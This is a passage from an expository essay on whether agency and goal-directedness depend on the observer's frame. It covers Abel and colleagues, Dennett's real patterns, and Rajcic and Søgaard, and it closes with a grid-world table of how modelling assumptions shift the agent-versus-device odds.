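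In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Alberta argue that the verdict depends on more of the observer's choices than where to draw the boundary. They take four conditions for agency, mostly from earlier work by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that an observer can judge whether a system meets each one only after making a further commitment. They call the set of these commitments a *reference frame*.

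The first condition is individuality, which means that an agent must be distinct from its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Whether it makes sense to count the stick as part of the person depends on the activity.

Second, an agent must be the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues decide such cases with the causal method of Kenton and colleagues. The result depends on which variables the observer puts in the model, and sometimes a system counts as an agent under one plausible set of variables but not under another.

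The third condition is having a goal. An observer can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as wanting the room to be at 20°. To dismiss this goal as meaningless, the observer needs a principle, such as a preference for simple goals or a requirement that the goal be useful for prediction.

The last condition is adaptivity, which requires that inputs affect what the system does. A policy that maps each state to an action adapts in the sense that different inputs produce different outputs, but it always does the same thing in the same state. Whether it counts as adaptive therefore depends on which changes the observer decides to count.

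Abel and colleagues then combine the conditions. Once the observer has chosen a boundary, a system is an agent exactly when it meets the other three conditions, so whether it is an agent must also depend on the frame.

This last step does not always hold, because a conjunction of frame-dependent conditions can have the same truth value in every frame. If a stone counted as adaptive only in frames where it had no meaningful goal, each condition would vary between frames, but the stone would never be an agent. The argument works for any system that counts as an agent in at least one frame, provided that an observer may change one commitment without changing the others. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work.

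They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that someone has to choose one. Their discussion suggests that Dennett's idea that it should be useful to treat the system as an agent might be turned into a rule for choosing frames by their predictive power. They leave open which rules are defensible.

### Patterns that are there anyway

Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* that the patterns an observer finds can be objective even though seeing them takes a particular point of view. He prints six pictures of 900 dots each, made by a program that drew five black bars and added different amounts of random noise. Listing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. "Five bars, with the following exceptions" takes fewer if there aren't too many exceptions. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits. If half are wrong, mentioning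 the bars doesn't shorten the description.

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A creature with different senses might never notice the bars, but they would still be there.

In the grid world, a description is shorter than the full list of moves when it predicts them better than random guessing. Both the agent and device mixtures do so on the roundabout path to the blue balloon, so both patterns are real by Dennett's standard, and the verdict "agent" means only that the agent pattern is the stronger one. On the circular path, only the device mixture does so, and there is no balloon-seeking pattern.

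Dennett thinks that real patterns can support more than one interpretation. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one with fewer errors, and both can get rich. Similarly, two interpretations of a woman called Ella could predict her behaviour equally well overall, even though one predicts that she will kill herself and the other doesn't. Each interpreter treats their own failed predictions as noise. Dennett holds that no deeper fact need settle which of them has described her real beliefs.

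This places Dennett between two other philosophers. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern also appears, with less noise, as structures in the brain. Richard Rorty thought that the pattern existed only in how observers see things. Dennett replies to Rorty that people successfully predict each other all day, whereas nobody has got rich by betting on astrological patterns. Millhouse (2021) defends a more realist version of Dennett's view, on which a system really has a pattern to the extent that a short program can compute the interpretation.

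### How fine-grained is a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical. They argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the framework used to model it. Their mouse and stone cases, described earlier, concern one measure, but their argument about how finely to specify a goal applies to all measures of goal-directedness.

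A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, or any piece. It might want the cheese only if it can eat it today, or only if it contains protein. A goal is a set of propositions {p₁, …, pₙ} that the system is trying to make true, and Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone could distinguish it from the goal with one more proposition, {p₁, …, pₙ₊₁}. If twenty details can each be included or left out, there are about a million versions of wanting cheese.

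An observer can distinguish some of these versions of the goal by experiment, for example by offering the mouse a different cheese. Others differ only in situations that never arise, so the observer may never know exactly which goal the mouse has.

An observer who can't tell which goal a system has may still be able to tell whether it has one. Suppose an observer splits the magenta goal into "reach the magenta balloon" and "reach it within a hundred moves", and divides the original weight equally between them. Both predict the same ten moves along the corridor, so the agent mixture's total doesn't change, and the odds stay at 6.5 to 1. If the observer instead gives all five goals equal weight, the share of the magenta goals rises from 1/4 to 2/5 and the odds rise to about 10 to 1. The problem is the prior, and dividing a goal's weight among its versions avoids it.

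Rajcic and Søgaard have a second argument, which this reply doesn't answer. Most models of a single agent assume that nothing else in the world is reasoning about it. With two mice in the maze, each can smell the cheese and watch the other. If one goes the wrong way, the second has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may have anticipated this. Calculating what each mouse should do becomes intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulating groups of agents and observing how goal-directed behaviour arises. They accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their models' assumptions and use them only where appropriate.

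### Agency as a fact about mechanism

Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of a perspective and can't be an objective feature of a system. They look for agency in how the system processes information. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also focuses on the inside of the system. It places the important boundary between internal levels, where a higher-level law governs the agent's behaviour, rather than between the body and its environment.

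However, something can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and anyone who uses the same frame will measure the same speed. The comparison has a limit, because physicists have an exact rule for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has one for agency.

Mechanistic accounts also need a frame. Kagan and colleagues themselves mention the fuzzy boundaries of systems nested inside other systems. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) deals with this by making the frame explicit. It measures how disturbances pass between an agent and its environment, treating both as subsystems specified by the observer. The experiment's description includes the boundary, the scale of observation and the time allowed for effects to appear, so another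 laboratory could use the same frame.

### Relative, but how arbitrary?

If the choice of frame were arbitrary in practice, reasonable changes to it should often reverse the verdict. The table shows how three such changes, made one at a time, affect the verdict for two paths from the grid world.

| Assumptions | Running in circles | Random moves |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 270 million to 1 for device | 12 to 1 for device |
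| Prior of 0.99 for "agent" | 2.7 million to 1 for device | 8 to 1 for agent |
| A constant goal added | over 60 million to 1 for device | 4 to 1 for agent |
| Device with one overall error rate | 3 trillion to 1 for device | about 500 to 1 for device |

The verdict on the circles stays the same under all three changes. An observer can still overturn it by adding the goal "keep going round this block". Under the published formula, even a very small weight for that goal is enough. But when both sides have a single error rate, the weight would have to exceed one in 256, and few observers would give that much to such a specific goal before seeing the path. Observers who treat errors evenly and don't tailor goals to the record are therefore unlikely to disagree much about the verdict.

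The verdict on the random moves changes with almost every assumption, from 8 to 1 in favour of "agent" to about 500 to 1 in favour of "device", so the label here reflects the observer's choices. But in every row, neither description predicts the moves better than guessing, so observers who disagree about the label can still agree that the path contains no pattern.

The thermostat is different again, because neither description has a clear advantage. A slight change in the language or the prior can reverse the verdict, and recording the same behaviour for longer won't settle it. But observers expect the heating to come on when the room gets cold, whether they call the thermostat an agent or a device.
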